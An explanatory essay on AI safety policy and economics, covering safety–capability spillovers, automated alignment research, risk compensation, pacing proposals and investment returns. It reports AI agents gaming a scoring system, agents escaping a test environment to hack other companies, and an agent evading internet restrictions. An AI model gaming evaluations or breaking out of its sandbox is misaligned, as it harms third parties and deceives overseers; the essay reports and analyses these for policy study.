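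The biggest weakness of learn-then-replay is that safety knowledge may go out of date. The main scenario assumes that everything researchers learn from the first model works equally well on the last. Gan finds that if only half of it carries over, research must be 107 percent as productive as he assumes to keep the policy under the ceiling, so the policy would fail even if his figure were right. Researchers can check whether a method they developed on one generation of models still works on the next, but they can't yet check it on models that outperform the best human experts, where most of the danger in this scenario lies.

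## Spillovers between safety research and capability research

Gan's main scenario assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability and that stronger models don't make safety research any faster. In practice, each kind of research can speed up the other. A developer who thinks AI has become safer may also decide to go faster.

Gan's rule for short delays gives a rough idea of how large a spillover must be to matter. At the start of his scenario, the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.39, and a one-month delay avoids about 0.117 of it. A discovery that brings everything forward by a month adds roughly the same amount. A safety technique that removes a tenth of all later hazard avoids 0.139, but if it also brings development forward by about 1.2 months, the added hazard cancels that reduction.

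### When safety work makes models more capable

The standard example of a spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the AI to give answers that this model rates highly. Safety researchers worked on RLHF as a way to get AI to do what people want, but it also made language models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

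Researchers disagree about whether work such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out arguments from both sides. Critics say that people prefer clever answers, so training a model on their preferences makes it cleverer. Defenders distinguish what a model can do from how readily people can direct it, and say that alignment concerns only the second. They add that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations even when its good behaviour does not. Ren and colleagues think verbal arguments like these are a poor guide. The downside of RLHF depends on how much sooner strong models arrived because of it, and neither side's arguments include an estimate of that.

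In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter standard, that safety research should make AI safer than it would have been at the same level of capability. A safety project can also increase general capability, a by-product called a capability externality. If this increase is large, the project may leave the balance between safety and capability no better than before. Both later worked on *Safetywashing*, which tests how far common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability.

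For that test, Ren and colleagues used the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of general ability, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which came to about 71 percent. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, so that the most capable model is the least safe.

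| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) written by people | −0.31 |
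| Resisting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation with capability is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks in this group. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety, which a company could do with these benchmarks because training a larger model is enough to improve its scores.

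Two measures of calibration can differ greatly in how closely they track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. On the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the weaker model gets 0.24 and the stronger one 0.09, because the score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models, the Brier score has a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

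These correlations show how safety scores vary with capability. The capability externality is the effect of safety work on capability, and measuring it would mean applying a safety technique to one model and checking whether its general ability improved. A safety benchmark can correlate closely with capability even if work on it doesn't speed up development. With only 26 models, correlations of around 0.3 or -0.3 could easily be due to chance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed.

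Later work came closer to the right experiment by holding the model fixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report new training methods for ten common faults, including deception and sycophancy. They rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, and still found an effective method for every fault. Targeted safety work can therefore succeed without a change in model size or a large loss of ability. But they checked only for losses, so their results can't show whether any of the methods made the models more capable.

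### When stronger models help safety research

One argument for continuing to develop AI is that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Some faults don't appear in weaker models, and others are too minor in those models to be worth measuring. Sycophancy, for example, was worse in the more capable models that Ren and colleagues tested.

This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest existing models. It justifies building stronger ones only if researchers would learn enough from them to outweigh the danger of creating them. Some work can start on small models. Chen and colleagues developed their methods on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but even those larger models are much smaller than frontier models.

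Stronger models can also do safety research themselves, and Chen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

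A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing a single benchmark. They also couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

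Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human proposal for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it used for training, while each person earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

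The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test or revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison is better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas than people.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on simulated conversations designed to bring out the ten faults. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 had worked on exactly the faults the test measured, so the result is weak evidence about alignment in general.

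All of this depends on being able to measure the fault. Chen and colleagues did not test rare or unknown faults, or whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

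The outlook is worse for research that has no reliable benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment work consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. A convincing but wrong solution can be worse than no solution, because researchers who don't know they have failed may approve a dangerous model.

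Another objection is that the same agents can speed up capability research, perhaps more than they speed up safety research. Chen and colleagues expect the hardest faults to appear only in tasks lasting several days, so each experiment will be slow. They suggest that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Risk depends on how much safety knowledge researchers have at each capability level. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes ten times as fast for a given amount of compute by the time the lab reaches the endpoint. Suppose safety research becomes three times as fast over the same period. Researchers then learn more about safety each month than they did at the start, but only 30 percent as much for each unit of capability gained. Automating both kinds of research increases safety progress per unit of capability only if safety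 research speeds up more than capability research does, or if people assign more of the agents to safety.

Capability research may also help safety indirectly, by making developers willing to give up more usefulness for it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that it increases this willingness, or "safety budget", in a developer that is reasonable but rushed, because extra usefulness matters less once a model is already very useful. A company with a barely competitive model might refuse a safety measure that makes the model 10 percent less useful, but accept the same measure for a much better model. This works only if the company cares about safety to begin with. The better model may also need the larger safety budget just to be as safe as the old one.

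### When safety makes developers bolder

Developers may move faster when AI becomes safer, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel part or all of a safety improvement. If each unit of development becomes half as dangerous and developers go 50 percent faster, total risk still falls by a quarter. If they go twice as fast, total risk stays the same, and at any faster pace it rises. For small changes, better safety reduces total risk only if a 1 percent fall in the danger of each unit raises the pace by less than 1 percent.

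The response can be abrupt when a developer must choose between a cautious option and a dangerous one. In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two countries racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or in some cases deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a country a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

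A simplified example with invented numbers shows why better safety can backfire. A country can deploy a weak version of an AI system with a 5 percent risk of disaster, or a powerful version that is worth 12 more to it. It would lose 100 in a disaster, so each percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 1. The country will therefore switch to the powerful version once safety research brings that version's risk below 17 percent, even though switching could raise the risk of disaster from 5 percent to almost 17 percent.

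| Risk of the powerful version | Version the country deploys | Risk it actually takes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Weak | 5% |
| 16% | Powerful | 16% |
| 10% | Powerful | 10% |
| 4% | Powerful | 4% |

When research cuts the risk of the powerful version from 20 to 16 percent, the risk the country takes more than triples. Further research then lowers that risk, but people are safer than they were at the start only once the risk of the powerful version falls below 5 percent.

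In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, both countries always deploy the most powerful version they can if its risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the country that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Safety improvements reliably reduce risk only when both countries are already as reckless as they can be, because better safety can't make them more reckless.

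Safety research is therefore more reliably helpful between bitter rivals, who would take the risk anyway. Countries with less to lose from defeat are deterred by smaller risks, so research has to make the technology even safer before it stops being counterproductive. Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major military powers have held back from using them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead.

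Taking more risk can be the right choice. If the country in the example bore all the harm from a disaster, it would accept a 16 percent risk only because the powerful version was worth it. Suppose a disaster would also cause a loss of 900 to other countries. Counting everyone, the powerful version is worth deploying only if its risk is below 6.2 percent. If the risk is between 6.2 and 17 percent, the country deploys it because it gains on average, even though the world as a whole loses on average.

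Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe studied the same problem in a 2022 working paper, which they turned into an interactive tool, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Users of the tool imagine a breakthrough that lets every developer cheaply align many AI systems, but not all of them. The forum post *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to think about how that research is deployed and governed. The post also mentions several ways in which more safety research reduces risk.

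Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a milder response among three competing labs that can adjust their speed gradually. A lab slows down only while another month of delay removes enough danger to be worth it. When safety research has removed much of the danger, delay removes less of it, so the labs speed up.

If every lab had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute and capability research stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formulas imply that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. In his model, the labs instead raise capability research to 75 percent, so the probability falls only to 54 percent. When safety research becomes more productive instead of larger, the faster race offsets 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

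The labs can react this strongly partly because the model ignores revenue from customers. When 25 percent of compute goes to safety and 75 percent to capability research, none is left to serve customers. A real lab would probably speed up less. Making safety research less productive doesn't slow the labs either. At three quarters of the productivity that Gan assumes, they put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, because waiting no longer improves safety much, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89 percent.

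Both models are illustrations, and neither uses data on how AI companies have responded to safety improvements. We therefore can't tell from them whether the real response offsets closer to a quarter of the safety gain or more than all of it.

### Which safety work to subsidise

Public money achieves most where companies have little reason to pay. A technique that makes a model more useful will attract private funding anyway, and subsidising it may speed up development. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain, or get worse, as models become more capable. Their results suggest that work on resistance to sycophancy and jailbreaks fits this description better than work on avoiding common misconceptions. They also want researchers who introduce safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability. A funder could also ask how a technique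 changes the general ability of a fixed model. A low correlation isn't enough to justify a grant, however, because a benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still measure nothing important.

If agents can test hundreds of methods at $4 an hour, the scarce inputs are good benchmarks and people who can check work that no benchmark covers. Subsidizing these inputs and access to existing frontier models would help safety research without funding stronger models.

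Giving labs free or cheap compute is riskier. If a lab already planned to use 5 percent of its compute for safety and then receives that amount free for safety work, it can move its own 5 percent to capability research. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise with its safety compute and fall as its system becomes more powerful, and θ is the strength of this second effect. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, doubling all compute multiplies the odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). This raises the odds by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16 percent if θ is 1.5.

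In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy to one developer does make AI safer, because it effectively creates a monopoly. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety.

Uncertainty about how much safety research advances capability also makes it harder to commit to a fixed safety budget. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the share of compute for safety before knowing how well the research works, provided that safety work doesn't also advance capability. If it does, the rule may turn out to cost much more or less than expected. It would therefore be worth delaying a larger programme somewhat to measure this spillover on a small one first.

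A subsidy for safety research needs to be paired with a limit on pace when fear of disaster is holding developers back. In the example of the two versions, a government could fund safety research on the powerful version and forbid anyone to deploy it until its risk fell below 5 percent. The ban would have no effect while the risk was 20 percent, because the country would choose the weak version anyway. It would start to matter at 17 percent, when the research had made the powerful version attractive enough to deploy. Where developers already go as fast as they can, the subsidy lowers risk even without a limit on pace. Gan's labs are in between, and a rule that kept capability research at 50 percent of compute would preserve the full fall in risk from 75 to 46 percent.

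## Do most proposals to reduce AI risk work by slowing development?

Much of the recent debate about AI risk is about how fast to develop it. In July, over 1,200 employees of frontier labs were reported to have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further and called for slower progress now (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can lower the risk with hardly any effect on innovation, and they reject the assumption that making AI safer mostly means building it more slowly.

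Suppose a government adopts a measure, but every new capability still arrives on its original date, perhaps because labs buy enough extra chips to make up the lost time. If the risk doesn't fall, the measure works only by slowing development. A six-month ban on training is one such measure, because researchers gain no extra time if labs catch up. A rule that labs must monitor their AI agents would still reduce risk, because monitoring can catch dangerous behaviour at any pace of development.

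A capability arrives when a lab first has it, whether or not customers can use it. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

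The test shows how a measure works, but we also need to ask whether the measure would in fact delay anything. Together the two questions give five kinds of proposal:

- Direct limits on pace, such as a pause.
- Conditional limits, which delay development only if something else happens, such as a model failing a safety test.
- Safety requirements that slow development as a side effect, for instance because a lab must finish an assessment before it can start training.
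- Transfers of money, compute or people to safety work.
- Measures with no noticeable effect on pace, such as protection for whistleblowers.

### Direct limits

The 2023 open letter that Koh and Sanguanmoo considered premature is the simplest case. Its signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also wanted labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, but that work didn't require one.

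Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of that period, which couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

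Amodei's September plan has three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The limits work by slowing development. The evaluators can reduce risk without slowing it, since they can report unsafe practices at any pace, although Amodei also wants them so that outsiders can verify the limits.

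The AI Futures Project offers the US government four options, three of which directly limit the pace of development. The simplest is a temporary pause in which labs may use their compute only to serve customers and must leave the rest idle. A lab could still generate training data to use when the pause ends, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

Another option would require labs to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that by-products of the safety research would add as much to capability research as another 5 percent of compute. If a lab had been spending 50 percent on capability research, as in Gan's scenarios, his assumption about diminishing returns implies that this research would slow to about 45 percent of its former speed, not counting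 any growth in the lab's compute.

The third proposal would let labs use an AI in their research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This rule partly passes the test, because an older model is less able to sabotage the research or make its successor serve its own goals, and that protection would remain even if the rule didn't delay the successor.

Amodei has since proposed a similar rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Their ban would have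 failed if such AI arrived on the same date as it would have without the ban.

### Limits that depend on a condition

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI labs asked for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which also describes the request. The proposal would not slow development by itself. If governments built these tools but never used them, the risk would stay roughly the same.

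Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider "pacing" a vague term and try to make it precise in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress. In their version, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff out of that research and into other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making automated research safer, or helping society withstand what AI can do.

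Fist and colleagues stress that AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. The policy would slow development in the sense used here, though, because AI advances would arrive later than they would have without it. If automated research would have made a year's progress at today's pace in one month, and the policy stretched that to four months, development would be slower than without the policy but three times as fast as today.

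Conditional limits have a political advantage because people who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself give up little by agreeing to them. These sceptics expect labs never to cross the threshold. The AI Futures Project similarly expects sceptics to accept its nine-month rule, because the rule has little effect unless AI research speeds up a great deal.

The group's fourth option is to cap the risk each company poses, a policy that Gan models. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would enforce the limit. The group regards this as the best regime in principle because pace is only an "imperfect proxy" for risk. Companies could meet the limit by adding safeguards as well as by slowing down, so much of the benefit would remain even if the limit did not delay new capabilities.

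The group also admits that the option depends on judgements that people can manipulate. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A ceiling on this year's risk also gives a lab little reason to pay for research that may help in five years. The group ranks the risk ceiling as the hardest option to carry out well because risk estimates are harder to check than shares of compute.

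Mandatory testing is another conditional limit. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. Outside testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. But a lab may still be able to use a blocked model internally, so blocking release may not delay the capability itself. It protects people from misuse by customers, but much less from a model that escapes during testing.

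Amodei's November principles partly close this gap. According to Common Dreams, they would require labs to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The assessments would delay development only as a side effect, but the thresholds could stop a lab that had fallen behind on safety.

Some companies already set conditional limits on themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Such a policy slows development only if the company stops when the safeguards aren't ready. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop in that case, and would no longer pause if it lacked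 a significant lead over a competitor.

### Transfers to safety work

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This proposal passes the test if the safety research works. Whether it also slows development depends on what the lab cuts to make room for that research. In Gan's split, capability and safety research together take 55 percent of compute. If that total stayed fixed, safety's third would be about 18 percent of compute, so capability research would fall from 50 to 37 percent and initially slow by about 14 percent. If the lab instead kept capability research at 50 percent, safety would need 25 percent, and the share for customers would fall from 45 to 25 percent.

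A floor on safety compute can therefore limit the pace of development if it is high enough. It is also hard to enforce, because a lab can label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests making labs publish the results of everything they do with this compute, along with most of the code. A lab that used it to make models more capable would then be funding research that all its rivals could use. However, researchers might avoid testing the lab's newest methods, since publishing the tests would reveal them. The group would begin with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable if all of it went to capability research, and raise it once the rules worked.

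OpenAI's experience shows why voluntary transfers need checking. In July 2023, the company promised a new team 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that month that the team had never received the promised amount. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it didn't grow with OpenAI's compute. If that compute had doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for his lab, 20 percent of the 2023 total would have been little more than 1 percent of the total two years later.

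### Rules that leave pace alone

The AI laws that governments have passed mostly require companies to disclose information. Under the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, a company writes a safety framework and a report on how each model complies with that framework, and sometimes sends them to a regulator. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish documents like the safety policies they were already writing voluntarily. Winter and Bullock add that SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks.

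None of this would delay a new model by much. Whether it lowers the risk depends on what people do with the information, and the early signs are mixed. Fist and colleagues point out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that labs can write one document for the law and keep another as their real policy. His example is Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

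Labs would find it harder to satisfy embedded evaluators with paperwork. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed that month, recommends similar steps, according to Amodei. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. So far the labs have given evaluators less access than an employee has, thezvi writes, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

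### The tally

If each measure counts once, the proposals discussed above contain 22 measures:

| How the measure works | Measures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct limit on pace | 2023 pause letter; Amodei's coordinated limits; his waiting period; the Sanders–Casar ban; the AI Futures Project's pause, customer share and nine-month rule | 7 |
| Conditional limit | "Pacing the Frontier"; the Institute for Progress's thresholds; the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling; Amodei's power to block models and his safety thresholds; company safety frameworks | 6 |
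| Slows as a side effect | Amodei's risk assessments before training | 1 |
| Transfer to safety | A third of research budgets; OpenAI's 20 percent pledge; the AI Futures Project's safety share | 3 |
| Independent of pace | Embedded evaluators; EU AI Act; SB 53; RAISE Act; White House Accord | 5 |

Fewer than a third of the measures limit the pace of development directly. Adding the conditional limits, which might never take effect, brings the share to 59 percent, so most proposals in this sample work by slowing development only if we count those limits. All three laws are in the bottom row, and none of the direct limits has become law.

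These percentages describe only this sample. Half of the 22 measures come from Amodei and the AI Futures Project, who were writing about pace. Some measures could also go in another row. The EU's rules might delay a release slightly, and the nine-month rule makes research safer as well as slower.

The 23 recommendations from Fist and colleagues are a useful comparison because they are much broader. None would directly slow an American lab. Six would develop ways to verify how people use AI chips and data centres, which would make a future limit easier to enforce. Three would slow AI development abroad by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, or by making it harder for rivals to copy American models. Two would probably speed up development in the United States, since they call for more electricity and would make data centres easier to build. The others concern information,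 government expertise, security, defences against cyber and biological attacks, and international cooperation.

This list has the opposite bias, because Fist and colleagues looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. A policy whose main effect is to delay AI would rarely qualify. Among all proposals, the share that would limit the pace of development is probably a minority, somewhere between the shares in the two lists.

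### When labs moved both levers at once

The pauses of 2026 are hard to classify because the companies slowed down and worked on safety at the same time. According to Axios, Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the models it was preparing to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and suspended internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that didn't meet its new, stricter controls.

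In September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The two-week pause in the summer had no such condition.

Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In November it delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced that pretraining would start at least six weeks late so that the company could improve the model's security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it will now start in January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026)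 reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait over time.

These pauses are short compared with the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a lab needs 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 16 percent, and a 90-day wait would at most double it. The actual delay would be smaller because staff could keep working with the older model while they waited.

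A short pause can still reduce risk by keeping a faulty system out of use until it is fixed. An airline that finds a crack grounds its planes for this reason, not to give engineers time to invent a better wing. When OpenAI suspended work that didn't meet its new controls, the main benefit was probably that it avoided running dangerous agents under safeguards that had just failed. Such a pause needs to last only as long as the repair, and this one would have reduced risk even if OpenAI later made up all the lost time.

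Anthropic's delay is closer to making time for new work. How much it achieves depends on how much security and alignment work the company does in those weeks, and on what happens to the compute that pretraining would have used. As in Gan's scenarios, the same delay achieves more if that compute goes to safety research than if it goes to customers. Nobody can tell from the announcement alone how much of any reduction in risk will come from the delay and how much from the extra work.

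### Is more time necessary?

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They propose more reporting by companies to governments, protections for whistleblowers, audits, and funding for independent testing. The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule that the US government proposed in 2024 and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

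The "radical" part is the budget, since Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost any amount on these preparations. They argue that when the stakes are this high, even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost, and the only downside they worry about is harm to innovation. This reasoning is incomplete, because the same 5 percent chance could justify any number of competing projects, and a government has to choose between them. But the measures they list are cheap compared with Jones's safety budgets. Fist and colleagues, for example, ask for at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre.

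Gan's model and Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that labs can reduce some risk without slowing development. Winter and Bullock don't claim that such measures will always be enough. They accept that governments may need to do more than prepare if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Amodei had supported many of the same policies, including transparency laws, and wrote that they "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". By September he had concluded that investing in risk prevention was not enough either without a slower pace.

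Preparation is also valuable partly because the government might later choose to slow AI down. A government with good information, trained auditors and flexible laws could impose a limit quickly and aim it at the right models. Rigid laws make this harder. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions. But a precise definition of which models to restrict would be worth much less if the government never intended to restrict anyone.

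The stronger claim that only more time will make AI safe enough is plausible for work that people can't hurry. If a model's bad behaviour appears only after two years of use, doubling the research budget won't reveal it in one. Public debate also takes time, and Amodei counts having time for it among the benefits of a slower pace. The claim is too strong for faults that researchers can already measure, because running more agents like those of Chen and colleagues could replace a lot of waiting.

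More time isn't enough by itself either, because a slowdown can backfire if safety research achieves nothing. Casar and Sanders propose a permanent ban, which avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on research. But the ban would have to hold indefinitely, and people would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought.

Winter and Bullock's case depends more on time than it first appears. One of their four premises is that governments will need years to build the institutions to govern transformative AI. Suppose this takes four years and the dangerous systems arrive in three. More money can't close the gap if the delay comes from training experts, passing laws and gaining the trust of companies. Slowing AI by a year would close it. So would starting a year earlier, without delaying any of AI's benefits, but the longer governments wait, the less they can do this. Members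 of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, the stage at which they are confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile. A government that started in 2026 and needed four years would be ready in 2030, at the end of that range.

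## Do companies invest too much or too little in AI?

People who want to slow AI development believe companies left alone will develop it too fast. Economists who study research usually worry that companies do too little of it, because an inventor keeps only part of what an invention is worth. Both concerns could apply to AI, which may bring outsiders both large benefits and large dangers. Which concern matters more depends on whether the last dollar invested adds more to the benefits or to the dangers.

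### The return to one more dollar

A company keeps investing until the last dollar earns just enough to satisfy its investors. The effect of that dollar on everyone is a sum:

social return = private return + benefits to users and later innovators − business stealing − added harm to others

Business stealing is profit that the company takes from its rivals. It raises the private return but adds nothing to the total, so it enters the sum with a minus sign. Investment is efficient when the social return on the last dollar equals the cost of that dollar. The company invests until its private return equals that cost, so companies invest too little if the last three terms add up to more than zero and too much if they add up to less.

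Suppose the last dollar a company invests in AI earns it $1.10, which is exactly what investors require. Users and later inventors gain $0.70, rivals lose $0.30 and other people suffer $0.20 of harm. The social return is $1.30, above the required $1.10, so more investment would be worthwhile. If the harm were $0.60 instead, the social return would be $0.90 and companies would be investing too much.

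Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use a shorter version with a single term for all spillovers. (Jones here is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not Charles Jones.) That term includes both gains and losses to others. Users gain when a product is worth more to them than its price, and rivals gain by imitating it. Later inventors can build on it, as the makers of millions of apps did with the smartphone, but they may also find that the easy discoveries have already been made. Business stealing and duplication, where several companies pay for the same discovery, reduce the social return to research.

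Whether companies invest too much or too little in AI is a separate question from whether AI is a financial bubble. If investors are too optimistic, the last dollar invested might return only $0.80 to them instead of the $1.10 they needed. With net spillovers of $0.50, it would still be a good investment for society. Telecoms companies lost a lot of money on fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, but people used the cables for years afterwards.

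### Why economists expect too little research

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) estimates what share of the gains from new technology innovators keep as profit, both for US business outside farming and for major industries. Nordhaus concluded that they keep only a minuscule fraction, which a 2004 version of the paper put at about 2.2 percent. Most of the rest goes to customers, because competitors copy the innovation and prices fall.

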